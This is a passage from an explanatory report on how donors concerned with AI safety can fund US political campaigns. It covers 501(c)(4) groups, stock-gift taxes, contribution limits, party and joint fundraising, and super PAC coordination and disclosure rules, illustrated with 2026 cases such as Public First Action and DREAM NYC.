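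In 2007 the FEC pointed to enforcement cases showing that a group's fundraising appeals can also take it over the $1,000 threshold. A federal appeals court struck down the agency's broadest rule on such appeals in 2009, but a group that wants to avoid registering with the FEC would still be unwise to promise supporters by email that it will spend their gifts on defeating a named senator.

### Taxes on cash and stock

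A donor who gives cash to a 501(c)(4) group gets no charitable deduction and owes no gift tax. The gift tax rule was uncertain until Congress settled it in December 2015 with the PATH Act. *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare* (Colvin 2017), a lawyer's article first published in 2004, warned that gifts above $11,000 might be taxable at rates of up to 48%, and reported that this risk alone had led some donors to prefer political organisations.

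Gifts of stock are more complicated than gifts of cash, and they matter more to AI safety donors, who hold much of their wealth in shares that have risen greatly in value. A donor who gives such shares to a 501(c)(4) group generally pays no tax on the gain. The group takes over the donor's basis, the original cost used to measure the gain, but it normally pays no tax when it sells the shares because it is tax-exempt.

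Under section 527(f) of the tax code, a social welfare group that spends on elections owes 21% of its net investment income or its electoral spending for the year, whichever is smaller. Gains from selling donated shares count as investment income. If a group sells shares for a $10 million gain and spends $3 million on elections in the same year, it owes 21% of $3 million, or $630,000. Ordinary lobbying doesn't trigger the tax, but pressing senators to confirm or reject a nominee can, because the section covers appointments to public office as well as elections.

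The tax applies only if the group sells the stock and does political work in the same tax year. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016) therefore advises the group to sell the stock in the year before it does any political work. The delay can be short, since a group can sell in December and spend in January. But if a donor gives shares in August of an election year, the group cannot wait until the next tax year to spend, because the election will be over by then.

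Donors to super PACs, parties and candidates' committees get less favourable tax treatment. Section 84, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 84 Transfer of appreciated property to political organizations*, taxes anyone who gives appreciated property to a political organisation as if they had sold it at its market value that day. Donating shares therefore saves no capital gains tax compared with selling them first.

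This comparison of the routes uses $10 million of listed shares that the donor has held for more than a year, with a basis of practically zero. It assumes that the donor pays the top federal rate of 20% on long-term gains plus the 3.8% surtax on investment income, and that the group pays 21% under section 527(f) out of the proceeds. It excludes state tax.

| Route | Tax | Most that can go to elections |
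|---|---|---|
| Donor sells the shares and gives the cash to a super PAC | $2.38 million | $7.62 million |
| 501(c)(4) group sells the shares and spends the money the next year; it has no other funds | None | Just under $5 million |
| 501(c)(4) group sells and spends in the same year; it has no other funds | About $0.95 million | About $4.5 million |
| 501(c)(4) group sells and spends the next year; other donors cover its non-electoral work | None | $10 million |
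| 501(c)(4) group sells and spends in the same year; other donors cover its non-electoral work | About $1.74 million | About $8.26 million |

A 501(c)(4) group is better for lobbying or public education because the whole $10 million can go to that work in any year. For elections, the better choice depends on the group's other funding. If it has none, the primary-activity rule reduces election spending by more than the tax savings add, and the super PAC gets over 50% more into the race. If the group already has a large gift restricted to education, the stock donor can get more into the race through the 501(c)(4) group than through the super PAC, even within a single year.

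This last result reverses older advice. In 2004, when the corporate rate was 35% and the rate on long-term gains was 15%, Colvin recommended that a donor sell the shares first and give cash if the group meant to spend on elections that year. Today's rates are 21% and 23.8%, so selling first is now slightly worse. State tax widens the gap for many of these donors. California taxes gains at up to 13.3%, which would raise the tax on a sale to $3.71 million and leave $6.29 million for the super PAC.

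A group can also avoid the section 527(f) tax on its own investment income by setting up a separate political fund. This works only for money that donors give directly to the fund, because a transfer from the group's general account counts as electoral spending. The fund must disclose its contributors.

### When donors' names become public

A 501(c)(4) group's annual tax return is public but doesn't name its donors. Since 2020 such groups haven't had to give the names even to the IRS, though they must keep a record and produce it on request. The return still lists the size of each large gift and, for gifts of stock, describes the property. Colvin recommended writing "publicly traded securities" instead of naming the company, because the details might reveal the donor. An entry for several million dollars of Anthropic shares, for example, would greatly reduce the number of possible donors.

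The return also arrives late. With an extension, a group that uses the calendar year can file its 2026 return in November 2027, a year after the election. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* notes that spending on federal races becomes public sooner, because FEC filings show the group's own campaign advertisements and its gifts to PACs, but usually not the donors behind them.

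Donors' names can become public in a few situations. FEC rules may require a group to name donors who paid for particular kinds of election messages, so a donor who earmarks a gift for a certain advertisement is more likely to be named than one who gives for general purposes. If the group has to register as a political committee, all of its significant donors become public. Donors may also identify themselves, as Anthropic did.

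### The dispute over Public First Action

Public First Action campaigns for laws that would force AI companies to be more open, but keeps its own donors' names private. Transformer's April 2026 article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic and calculated that at least $5.5 million from people whom voters could not identify had passed through the group to its super PACs. Anthropic, the only donor to have come forward, had barred the use of its gift for elections, so the money must have come from others. By the same reasoning, the unattributed sum had grown to $26.3 million by November.

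The criticism was sharper because Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, names its donors, who include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer acknowledged that Leading the Future is not fully transparent. It funds a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, which almost certainly has undisclosed donors too, but that group was not its main means of influencing elections.

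Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher and the largest individual donor to its super PACs whose name was then public, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He had given $500,000 under his own name to counter the AI industry's political spending. Many 501(c)(4) groups do fund super PACs, and the law permits it. The arrangement also has a substantive defence, part of which Transformer conceded. Disclosure by AI companies is meant to reveal dangers in their products, while disclosure of campaign money is meant to prevent corruption, so a person can consistently care much more about the first. Donors who work in the industry may also have private reasons to avoid attention, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities file their major donors' names with the state. That ruling doesn't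 guarantee anonymity in politics, and Chung thinks Congress could probably require more disclosure as a condition of tax exemption.

The group's position became harder to defend in June 2026. It gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The super PAC then spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Colorado congressional primary and $1 million against his opponent. Rutinel won before the source of the money became public, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The super PAC's next report was not due until July, and its online advertisements discussed immigration and drug prices, apparently without mentioning AI.

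A spokesperson for Public First Action confirmed the gift and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself and would presumably report the contribution on time. That would answer a claim that the group broke the law, but Transformer had made no such claim, and the reply doesn't explain why neither organisation told voters about the gift before they voted. Transformer described the transaction, without naming the organisations, to Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that favours stricter campaign finance law. She compared it to forming a committee just before an election so that its donors' names come out afterwards.

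Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects to undisclosed election money whichever side it helps, and counts Anthropic among the companies and executives buying influence over their own regulation. Secrecy also creates a narrower, practical problem for safety donors. Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, but the accusation is less persuasive because Public First Action won't say who pays for its own campaigns.

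These donors could also give publicly. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

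## Contribution limits for candidates, parties and ordinary PACs

Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups cannot give to federal candidates, so campaigns depend on hard money, meaning contributions made under federal limits to candidates, parties and ordinary PACs. A campaign can spend hard money on staff, rallies and its own advertisements, and broadcasters charge candidates less for airtime than they charge super PACs. Because of the limits, one rich donor can add very little to a single campaign, so how quickly it raises hard money depends mostly on how many people give.

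### The federal limits

The FEC published these limits for 2025–2026. A "multicandidate" PAC is one that has passed a waiting period and two other tests.

| Recipient | From an individual | From a new PAC | From a multicandidate PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| PAC | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
| State and local party committees in one state | $10,000 a year combined | $10,000 a year combined | $5,000 a year combined |
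| National party committee | $44,300 a year | $44,300 a year | $15,000 a year |
| Each special party account | $132,900 a year | $132,900 a year | $45,000 a year |

Each major party has three national committees, each with its own contribution limit: the national committee itself, a Senate campaign committee and a House campaign committee. Their special accounts pay for recounts and other legal proceedings, for headquarters buildings and, at the national committee only, for the presidential convention.

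The FEC adjusts the $3,500, $44,300 and $132,900 limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, but the $5,000 and $10,000 limits are fixed. According to Inside Political Law (2025), a legal blog, the $3,500 limit applies from November 6, 2024 to November 3, 2026, although the FEC announced it only in late January 2025. If the FEC keeps to that pattern, a gift made in December 2026 to a 2028 candidate will fall under a limit that won't be announced until early 2027. A donor who gives $3,500 now will probably be able to give a little more after that announcement.

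### Counting donors

Primaries and general elections count as separate elections, so one person can give a candidate up to $7,000 across the two. Each spouse has a separate limit, and Political Law Briefing (2025) lists a married couple's maximum as $7,000 per election, or $14,000 in all. Because the limits are the same regardless of wealth, giving one candidate $1 million takes at least 143 individual donors or 72 couples.

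A campaign may collect both halves of a donor's $7,000 before the primary, but it must hold the general-election half in reserve and return it if the candidate loses the primary, unless the donor agrees to another use. A campaign therefore needs 286 donors to raise $1 million that it can spend before the primary, twice as many as it needs to raise $1 million across both elections.

Donors mostly lose any unused primary contribution limit on the day of the primary. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a gift with no written designation counts toward the next election for that office, so someone who first hears of a House candidate in July, after a June primary, can normally give only $3,500. The donor may designate a gift for the primary in writing, but the campaign can accept such gifts only up to its remaining net debts from that election, so a candidate without debts can accept none. A candidate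 who ended the primary $200,000 in debt could accept another $3,500 from each of 57 late donors, which would free other money for the general election.

Contribution limits reset after the general election. A supporter can give a House member $7,000 for 2028 the day after the 2026 election. A senator who has just won a six-year term can accept the same $7,000 for 2032, but the supporter normally can't give that senator more until after the 2032 election.

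Federal law no longer limits the total that one person can give to candidates, parties and PACs combined. The Supreme Court struck down that cap in *McCutcheon v. FEC* in 2014. The cap was $123,200 for 2013–2014, according to Justice Kagan's dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* (2026). A donor can now give $7,000 to each of 100 candidates, for a total of $700,000. This helps donors who want good relations with many members of Congress, but not those who care about only one race.

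### What AI company employees gave

Because the limits apply to each donor, the number of donors matters, and the field's most useful source of hard money may be a workforce of well-paid people who worry about AI. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The median donation was $3,500, the limit for one election, and the median donor had given $6,500 in total.

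The average was much higher, at more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. A few large donors account for the difference. The top three had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together about a third of the total. The largest sum exceeds the old overall cap for 2013–2014, before adjusting for inflation.

Alex Bores received $186,000 of the money and Scott Wiener more than $110,000. Both had written state AI safety laws and were running for Congress. Because each donor could give a candidate at most $7,000, Bores's share required at least 27 donors. If all 70 or so donors had given him the maximum, he would have received about $490,000. For this workforce to give one candidate $1 million, about twice as many people would have had to give.

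OpenAI's employees had given more than $300,000 in 162 donations, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the employees who gave the most sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although OpenAI president Greg Brockman wanted him to lose.

These counts are approximate. Donors report their own employers, and Transformer found that one person whose $17,500 in gifts was listed under OpenAI had moved to Anthropic in 2024. The filings also leave out people who give a campaign less than $200.

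Transformer argues that money on this scale could help decide congressional races. It quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs. He sees value in letting the candidate direct the money and points out that an outside group's mistake can hurt the candidate it means to help. The argument is plausible, particularly early in a race, when a campaign needs to hire people before it can do anything else. But the article also puts AI super PACs' spending on races at $25 million, about 28 times what Anthropic's staff had given, and it gives no example of a race that hard money decided.

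Steinhauser adds that individual gifts may attract less hostility than super PAC money, which is probably true of each gift taken alone. But campaigns must try to collect the name of the employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so a journalist can add up the donations from a company's staff in an afternoon and present them as a bloc.

### Ordinary PACs and the six-month wait

A new PAC can give a candidate $3,500 per election, the same as an individual. To give $5,000, it must qualify as a multicandidate committee. According to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee*, it must have been registered for at least six months, received contributions from at least 51 people, and contributed to at least five federal candidates.

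The rules set no minimum size for any of these contributions, so an organiser with a good mailing list could meet the last two conditions in a day with very small sums. The six-month wait can't be shortened, so a PAC that registers after early May of an election year will still be under the lower limit in November, unless it is affiliated with a committee that has already qualified. If so, it shares that committee's $5,000 limit for each candidate.

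A PAC that misses the deadline can give each candidate $1,500 less per election, but it can give more to a national party committee. The annual limit on those party contributions is $44,300 for a new PAC and $15,000 for a multicandidate PAC.

An ordinary PAC is constrained more by the limit on what it can receive than by the limit on what it can give to candidates. Each person can contribute at most $5,000 a year, so ten wealthy donors can provide only $50,000, enough for 14 gifts of $3,500. An ordinary PAC suits a large group whose members would rather give once and leave the choice of candidates to someone who follows the races.

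Anthropic registered a PAC called AnthroPAC on April 3, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees fund it voluntarily, because federal law bars the company from giving its own money to candidates. Each employee may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, whichever candidates it supports. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* describes a bipartisan board, but mistakenly gives the $5,000 limit as "per candidate".

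AnthroPAC's six months ended on October 3, a month before the general election and after nearly all the primaries. When Transformer wrote about it in the spring, the PAC had raised $119,019, enough for 34 contributions at the lower limit or 23 at the higher one, and had not yet chosen any candidates. The total was about a seventh of what the employees had already given directly, so the PAC was a minor source of money. It may matter more as a way for the company to build relationships with members of both parties.

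A company's PAC can also forward gifts that employees direct to a named candidate, so a campaign can receive several dozen cheques at once. According to the FEC's *Earmarked contributions forwarded by the SSF* ("SSF" is the agency's term for a PAC connected to a company or union), these gifts count against each employee's own limit, and the company itself may never forward them.

### How party money changed in June 2026

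A party committee can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, although the national and Senate committees may together give a Senate candidate up to $62,000 per campaign. The caps on spending that a party coordinates with a candidate were higher. In 2026 a national party's cap was $65,300 for most House candidates and ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state's population.

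*NRSC v. FEC* removed those caps, which covered much more than advertising. In her dissent, Kagan describes a campaign that made its own advertisement and then sent the party the invoice. She notes that a candidate could do the same with bills for polling, rent or catering, which makes this kind of party spending nearly as useful to the candidate as cash.

House Republicans used the ruling within about two months. By early September, their campaign committee had reserved nearly $8.7 million of coordinated advertising in more than 20 races, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP flexes campaign cash advantage with ad barrage*. That is an average of at most about $430,000 a race, which is more than six times the old cap for most House seats. The Democrats' House committee had not reserved any coordinated advertising for the general election by then.

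### How much one donor can send through a party

The ruling did not change the limits on gifts to parties, but a donor can give one party more than $1.5 million in a single year by giving the maximum to each of its committees and accounts.

| Where the money goes | Limit for each | Number | Total for one year | Can it pay for a candidate's campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National party committees, general accounts | $44,300 | 3 | $132,900 | Yes |
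| State parties | $10,000 | 50 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Special accounts | $132,900 | 7 | $930,300 | Only for recounts and other legal proceedings |
| **Total** | | | **$1,563,200** | **$632,900 without the special accounts** |

Most of the total is of little use to a donor who wants to affect an election, because parties cannot use the special accounts to buy a candidate's advertisements. They can use them to pay lawyers in a recount, and since 2014 they have been able to coordinate that spending with candidates without limit.

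The remaining $632,900 is a lot of hard money for one person. It is a yearly figure, so a donor who gave in both 2025 and 2026 could have given about $1.27 million, while someone who became interested in August 2026 could use only that year's allowance. A donor who wants allies in both parties can give the same amounts to each.

State parties supply most of the sum, and federal law lets them transfer unlimited amounts to the national party. These transfers can be quick. The Supreme Court dissent cites the Alaska Republican Party, which received nearly $2.7 million from a Trump fundraising committee on October 15, 2020, and sent all of it to the national committee the same day.

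### Joint fundraising

A joint fundraising committee lets a donor write one cheque instead of 53. The participating candidates and parties sign an agreement on how to divide the money, open a separate account and tell donors the formula. The committee then splits each cheque among its members, up to the donor's limit for each. If the formula would put one member over the limit, the committee reallocates the excess to the others and must return whatever none of them can accept, according to the FEC.

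Kagan describes the largest version, a committee made up of a presidential candidate, the national party and 50 state parties. One donor can give it $551,300: $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $500,000 for the state parties. That is about 80 times the limit on direct gifts to the candidate, and most of it can reach the national party within days.

In 2024, Kamala Harris's joint fundraising committee included 50 state parties and Donald Trump's included 48. Both received cheques from several donors who gave the most that the party limits allowed. The controlling opinion in *McCutcheon* had called a $500,000 cheque to a committee of this kind "divorced from reality".

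Committees for congressional candidates are usually smaller, and the advertised maximum can mislead. The Emmer Victory Committee, which raises money with the Minnesota congressman Tom Emmer, accepts up to $332,100 a year from one person. It divides the money in this order:

1. $7,000 goes to Emmer's campaign, half for the primary and half for the general election.
2. $5,000 goes to his leadership PAC, a PAC that a politician uses mainly to support other candidates.
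3. $44,300 goes to the general account of the House Republicans' campaign committee.
4. $265,800 goes to that committee's legal and building accounts.
5. $10,000 goes to the local party.

Lawyers and buildings therefore receive 80% of a maximum cheque, and only $66,300 goes to accounts that can pay for campaigning. A donor who understood the formula could instead give $56,300, enough to fill the first three items, and send the local party its $10,000 separately. The campaigning accounts would receive the same amount, and the donor would spend a fifth as much.

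Covington, a law firm, expects the congressional campaign committees to build larger joint fundraising committees now that parties can coordinate unlimited spending with candidates. A committee that included 50 state parties would give House and Senate candidates the arrangement that presidential nominees already have.

### What a donor may ask for

A donor who gives $551,300 through a candidate's joint committee cannot lawfully require the party to spend it on that candidate. Under the eCFR regulation *Earmarked contributions*, any "designation, instruction, or encumbrance" that directs money to a candidate, whether written, spoken or implied, makes that money a contribution to the candidate. A cheque to the party "for Smith" counts toward the donor's $3,500 limit for Smith, and anything above that limit is illegal.

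The justices in *NRSC v. FEC* disagreed about how much this rule prevents. The majority held that contribution limits, the earmarking rule and public disclosure together are enough to stop donors from evading the limit on gifts to candidates. A party can spend an unrestricted gift in other races, and the majority said that a donor's mere hope about where the money will go is not corruption. The majority also noted that most states already let parties coordinate freely with their candidates and that no evidence of corruption by this route had emerged.

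Kagan answered that nobody needs to earmark anything. The donor gives to the "John Smith Victory Fund" without instructions, the state parties pass the money up, and the national party pays Smith's bills, with everyone involved understanding what has happened. Even if Smith promised the donor a vote in return for the gift, the earmarking rule would not apply. The promise would still be bribery, which matters for anyone who gives while a bill is pending. In her view, disclosure shows the public that someone made a large gift but cannot show whether there was a deal behind it.

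Kagan seems to be right about what the rule catches, but the majority relies on the party's independence, which matters more to a safety donor. Parties want to win seats, and the Republicans' first coordinated advertisements went to competitive races. A legislator who champions AI safety from a secure seat would have been unlikely to get any. A donor who gives to a party can't make it consider candidates' positions on AI when it decides whom to support.

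Coordinated party spending also supports nominees in general elections, so it comes too late to help a donor's preferred candidate win a primary. In a district that one party always wins, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

Hong and colleagues think the Court's reliance on the earmarking rule may lead the government and watchdog groups to examine large party gifts more closely for signs that the party served as a conduit. An email to colleagues proposing that everyone give to the party "to help Smith" could look bad in such an inquiry. At the time of the ruling, the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to issue advisory opinions on doubtful cases, so Covington advised donors to rely on their own lawyers.

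A donor who wants to give hard money quickly has to choose between controlling where it goes and giving a large sum alone. A donor who recruits 142 other people can send $1 million to a chosen candidate. One person can give $632,900 through party committees in a few days, but party officials will decide where it goes.

### State limits

Much of the law on AI safety has come from the states, which set their own limits for state races. California's are higher than the federal ones. For 2025–2026, a person may give $5,900 per election to a candidate for the legislature and $39,200 to a candidate for governor. It would take 13 people to give a candidate for governor $1 million across the primary and general elections, compared with 143 for a candidate for Congress.

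New York is closer to the federal system. Its limits per election are $3,000 to a candidate for the state assembly, $5,000 for the state senate and $9,000 for statewide office. California and New York both let companies give to state candidates, although New York limits each company to $5,000 a year in total. Anthropic could therefore contribute to a California legislator from its own funds, which it can't do for a member of Congress.

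Campaigns for state legislatures are usually much cheaper than those for Congress, so a modest sum pays for a larger share of one. Beale (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that employees gave to candidates and political committees in the state as lawmakers considered new AI safety rules. The total is less than a tenth of what Anthropic's staff had given to federal campaigns by March, but it went to people who might soon vote on those rules.

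## Super PACs and independent spending

A donor who decides in May to put $1 million into a June primary has few lawful ways to do it. The candidate can accept only $3,500 for that election. If the donor gave to a party, its officials would choose which races to support, and a new 501(c)(4) group would have to spend at least as much on other work. A super PAC can accept the full $1 million in one transfer and spend it all on the race without prior government approval.

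### From a decision to an advertisement

The quickest option is to give to an existing super PAC, because its organisers have already finished the paperwork. *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), a law firm's memo from Political Law Briefing, describes the few extra steps needed to set up a new one.

| Step | Does the law require it? | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporate | No, but lawyers advise it to limit liability | Drafting bylaws and choosing a board |
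| Appoint a treasurer | Yes; without one the PAC may not receive or spend money | Finding someone willing to take legal responsibility |
| Get a tax number | Yes | Very little; the form is online |
| Register with the FEC | Yes, within 10 days of passing $1,000 in contributions or spending | Very little; the form is online |
| Open a bank account | Yes | The bank's own checks |
| Transfer the money | No cap on the amount | Very little if the donor has cash |
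| Produce the advertisement | Only the "paid for by" notice | Research, scripts, filming and legal review |
| Buy airtime | No | Finding free slots and satisfying the station |

The 10-day registration deadline doesn't delay organisers, because it starts only after the committee has passed the $1,000 threshold. The FEC also lets a committee register before it reaches the threshold, and in practice organisers should do so, since most banks ask to see the registration form before they open an account. A federal super PAC becomes tax-exempt when it registers for its tax number, without needing a ruling from the IRS.

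No rule sets how long production and booking take, so the best guide is how fast recent groups have moved. Progressive Unity Fund, a super PAC formed on May 8, 2026, began raising money in the first week of June and spent more than $1.8 million on a single House race in New York's June 23 primaries, according to City & State's *How big money scrambled to support Espaillat in the final weeks* (2026). On June 10, the consultants behind it created a second super PAC, Real Fight NYC, for another race. Within 13 days, the second group had raised $700,000 and released a new advertisement attacking a candidate for questioning where its money came from.

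Another new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, launched its first advertisements five days before the vote (Wimbish, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, 2026). It had raised $5 million and spent $250,000 on two videos. State rules can be just as permissive. New York Focus' *Mystery Donor Spends Record-Breaking $850K on Jessica Ramos’s Senate Challenger* (2026) describes a state super PAC that registered and received $850,000 on the same day, a week before the primary.

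Experienced political professionals can therefore start a super PAC and run an advertisement within two weeks. A group of AI researchers with no media buyer would probably take longer. Progressive Unity Fund and Real Fight NYC moved quickly, but both of the House candidates they supported lost.

Organisers set up the second New York super PAC because gifts to the first were restricted. The first, Progressive Unity Fund, had collected $400,000 meant for one candidate, Antonio Reynoso, before its organisers decided to concentrate on another, Adriano Espaillat. They couldn't spend the Reynoso money on Espaillat, so they moved it to the new committee. Donors who want a super PAC to react quickly therefore have reason to be cautious about tying a gift to one race.

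### What a super PAC may not discuss with a campaign

The eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?* gives the test for when an advertisement or other public message is coordinated with a candidate, and so becomes an illegal contribution from the super PAC. The message must meet all three parts:

1. **Payment.** Someone other than the candidate or party pays for at least some of it.
2. **Content.** It expressly supports or opposes a federal candidate, reuses the campaign's own material, or meets one of several other standards. One of these covers any public message that names a House or Senate candidate and runs in that candidate's district or state within 90 days of the election.
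3. **Conduct.** The payer and the campaign have had one of several kinds of contact.

Nearly every super PAC advertisement meets the first two parts, so the case usually depends on conduct. The super PAC may not run an advertisement because the candidate asked for or suggested it. Its staff also may not propose an advertisement to the campaign and run it once the campaign agrees. The candidate may not help decide what the advertisement says, who will see it, or where and when it runs. If the super PAC learns about the campaign's "plans, projects, activities, or needs" in a substantial discussion, it may not use that information for its advertisements. Such information includes unpublished polls, advertising schedules and budgets. The rule can apply even if the two sides never agreed to work together.

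Consultants are a legal risk for super PACs because they often work for candidates too. A super PAC can hire a firm that has advised the candidate on media, polling or fundraising in the previous 120 days, but the firm may not use or pass on what it learned if that information matters to the advertisement. The same rule applies to former campaign staff, so someone who left a campaign on March 1 would be covered until June 29, after a June 23 primary. A firm can protect itself with a written firewall policy that keeps the two sets of staff apart, unless the information gets through anyway. If the information passes only through a vendor or former employee, the super PAC has made an illegal contribution but the candidate hasn't accepted one.

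Another exception lets a candidate answer questions about policy. Most of the conduct rules also don't apply to information from a public source, which includes press releases, interviews and any publicly available website, according to the FEC's *Coordinated communications*. A super PAC can therefore build its advertisements from the candidate's speeches and website without speaking to the campaign.

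Suppose an engineer gives $500,000 to a super PAC and later meets the candidate it supports at a fundraiser. She can safely ask where the candidate stands on mandatory testing of AI models. But suppose the candidate then mentions that the campaign can't afford television ads in the last week, which is information about the campaign's needs. If she tells the super PAC and it buys ads for that week, the ads could count as coordinated with the campaign, depending on whether she is acting as the super PAC's agent. A donor who has no say in the spending has a better defence than one who approves the scripts.

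Broadcasters post candidates' bookings in public files online, so if the super PAC's media buyer had already noticed the empty week there, the super PAC could also argue that it used public information. That defence would not help if the candidate had said that somebody ought to cover the last week, because the exception for public information doesn't apply to requests and suggestions.

This rule is awkward in a small field where donors, candidates and policy staff often know one another. A donor can legally give $3,500 to a campaign and $500,000 to a super PAC that supports it. The simplest precaution is for a large donor to discuss only policy with the campaign.

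### The price of airtime

Federal law gives candidates cheaper airtime. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, broadcasters cannot charge a candidate more than the lowest unit charge, the price their most favoured commercial advertiser pays for the same kind of slot. That period began on May 9 for the New York primary and on September 4 for the November election. Super PACs have no such protection and pay whatever price the station can get when demand is highest.

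There is little good evidence on how much more PACs pay for ads than candidates do. In *When is a dollar not a dollar?*, an essay on political giving, Quirk estimates that PACs usually pay two to three times as much as candidates for the same ad slots at peak times, but gives no price data. The ratio must vary with the market and how crowded the race is.

If the estimate is right, $1 million from a super PAC buys the airtime that a campaign could get for $333,000 to $500,000. A campaign would need 96 to 143 people giving $3,500 each to raise that much for one election. A single super PAC donor can therefore buy as much airtime as about a hundred campaign donors, though at two to three times the price.

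Stations may also refuse a super PAC's advertisement, whereas they must give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime and may not censor what candidates say. Because stations can be liable for defamation in a super PAC's advertisement, their lawyers may ask for evidence supporting an attack. A group making its first advertisement a week before an election should have that evidence ready when it submits the file.

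The candidate discount covers only broadcast, cable and satellite advertising. It gives candidates no advantage in online advertising, mail or door-to-door canvassing. These methods suit smaller super PACs, particularly in a place like Manhattan, where most people who see a television advertisement for a district's race can't vote in it.

### When voters learn who paid

A super PAC files two kinds of report, and those on spending are due quickly. Until the 20th day before an election, a super PAC that spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures in a race must report it within 48 hours. After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Both deadlines are counted from when the advertisement reaches the public. The FEC has long made these notices searchable on the day they arrive, according to its *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, but they list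 what a super PAC bought without naming its donors. For example, a notice that Dream NYC (2026), a small super PAC, filed on June 11 lists the race, the firm it paid and the $55,034 it spent on mailers.

Super PACs disclose their donors' names in periodic reports, which are slower. In an election year, they file either monthly or quarterly. Quarterly filers must also report 12 days before any primary in which they are active, but that report covers only the period up to the 20th day before the vote. For the June 23 primary, the cut-off was June 3.

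| Date of gift | Donor named by a quarterly filer | Donor named by a monthly filer |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | June 11 | June 20 |
| June 1 | June 11 | July 20 |
| June 4 to June 23 | July 15 | July 20 |

A donor who gave on June 4 could stay unnamed until three weeks after the primary, even though the super PAC had to report its spending almost immediately. A monthly filer could withhold the name of anyone who gave on or after June 1. General elections leave a similar gap. In 2026, a super PAC didn't have to disclose a gift made after October 14 until the report due on December 3, a month after the election.

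Both new super PACs in New York followed this calendar. Real Fight NYC named its donors on July 15 and Progressive Unity Fund on July 20, but the disclosures were incomplete. City & State found that Next NY Inc., a 501(c)(4) group whose backers remain unknown, had given $1.45 million to Progressive Unity Fund and $300,000 to Real Fight NYC.

The delay is legal, but it can distract from a campaign's message. Reynoso's opponent called on Real Fight NYC to name its donors and suggested that a pro-Israel lobbying group might be among them. The super PAC spent part of its short existence arguing about its funding. Its filing, which came after the primary, listed no money directly from the lobbying group.

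### DREAM NYC

DREAM NYC, which supported Alex Bores in the same primary, shows that a super PAC can start with very few donors. Its first donor was Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, who gave $50,000. Transformer first described him as the super PAC's creator, then corrected this to say he was initially its only donor.

By the end of March the group had raised $402,510, all but $10 of it from three people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Ziegler had given $290,000. Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed 12 days before the primary, lists five more gifts between April 1 and June 3, including $200,000 from an OpenAI employee in April and another $500,000 from Ziegler on May 5. These gifts brought the total to just over $1.2 million.

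Seven named people supplied almost all of that money. If each had instead given Bores the legal maximum for the primary, his campaign would have received $24,500.

DREAM NYC also spent its money quickly. Between April 1 and June 3, it paid out $924,914. Without Ziegler's May gift it would have had $528,836 available, so it must have spent at least $396,000 of his $500,000 within 29 days. By June 3 it had spent 91% of all the money it had ever raised.

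About 84% of its spending in 2026 went on independent expenditures, and the rest on consultants, research, lawyers and fees. That share is higher than Transformer's complaint about high salaries at super PACs might suggest. You Can Push Back, a larger group in the same race, spent a smaller share on independent expenditures. It started the year with nothing and had received $3.5 million by the end of April, nearly all of it from Chris Larsen. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes Larsen as a crypto billionaire and an investor in Anthropic. By the end of May, the group had spent $1.9 million on independent expenditures and just over $1 million on operating costs (You Can Push Back, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements*, 2026). Some of those operating costs may have paid for useful campaigning, since they include $350,000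 for a consultant on a field programme.

DREAM NYC's speed advantage didn't give it much influence in the race. Fortune (2026) reports that pro-safety super PACs, including those of Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. DREAM NYC's $918,782 in independent expenditures by June 3 was about a twentieth of the pro-Bores total. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had no large backing from an AI company. The same $1.2 million would probably have had more effect in a race nobody else was funding, or in this one before the larger groups arrived.

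### Asking the FEC for permission

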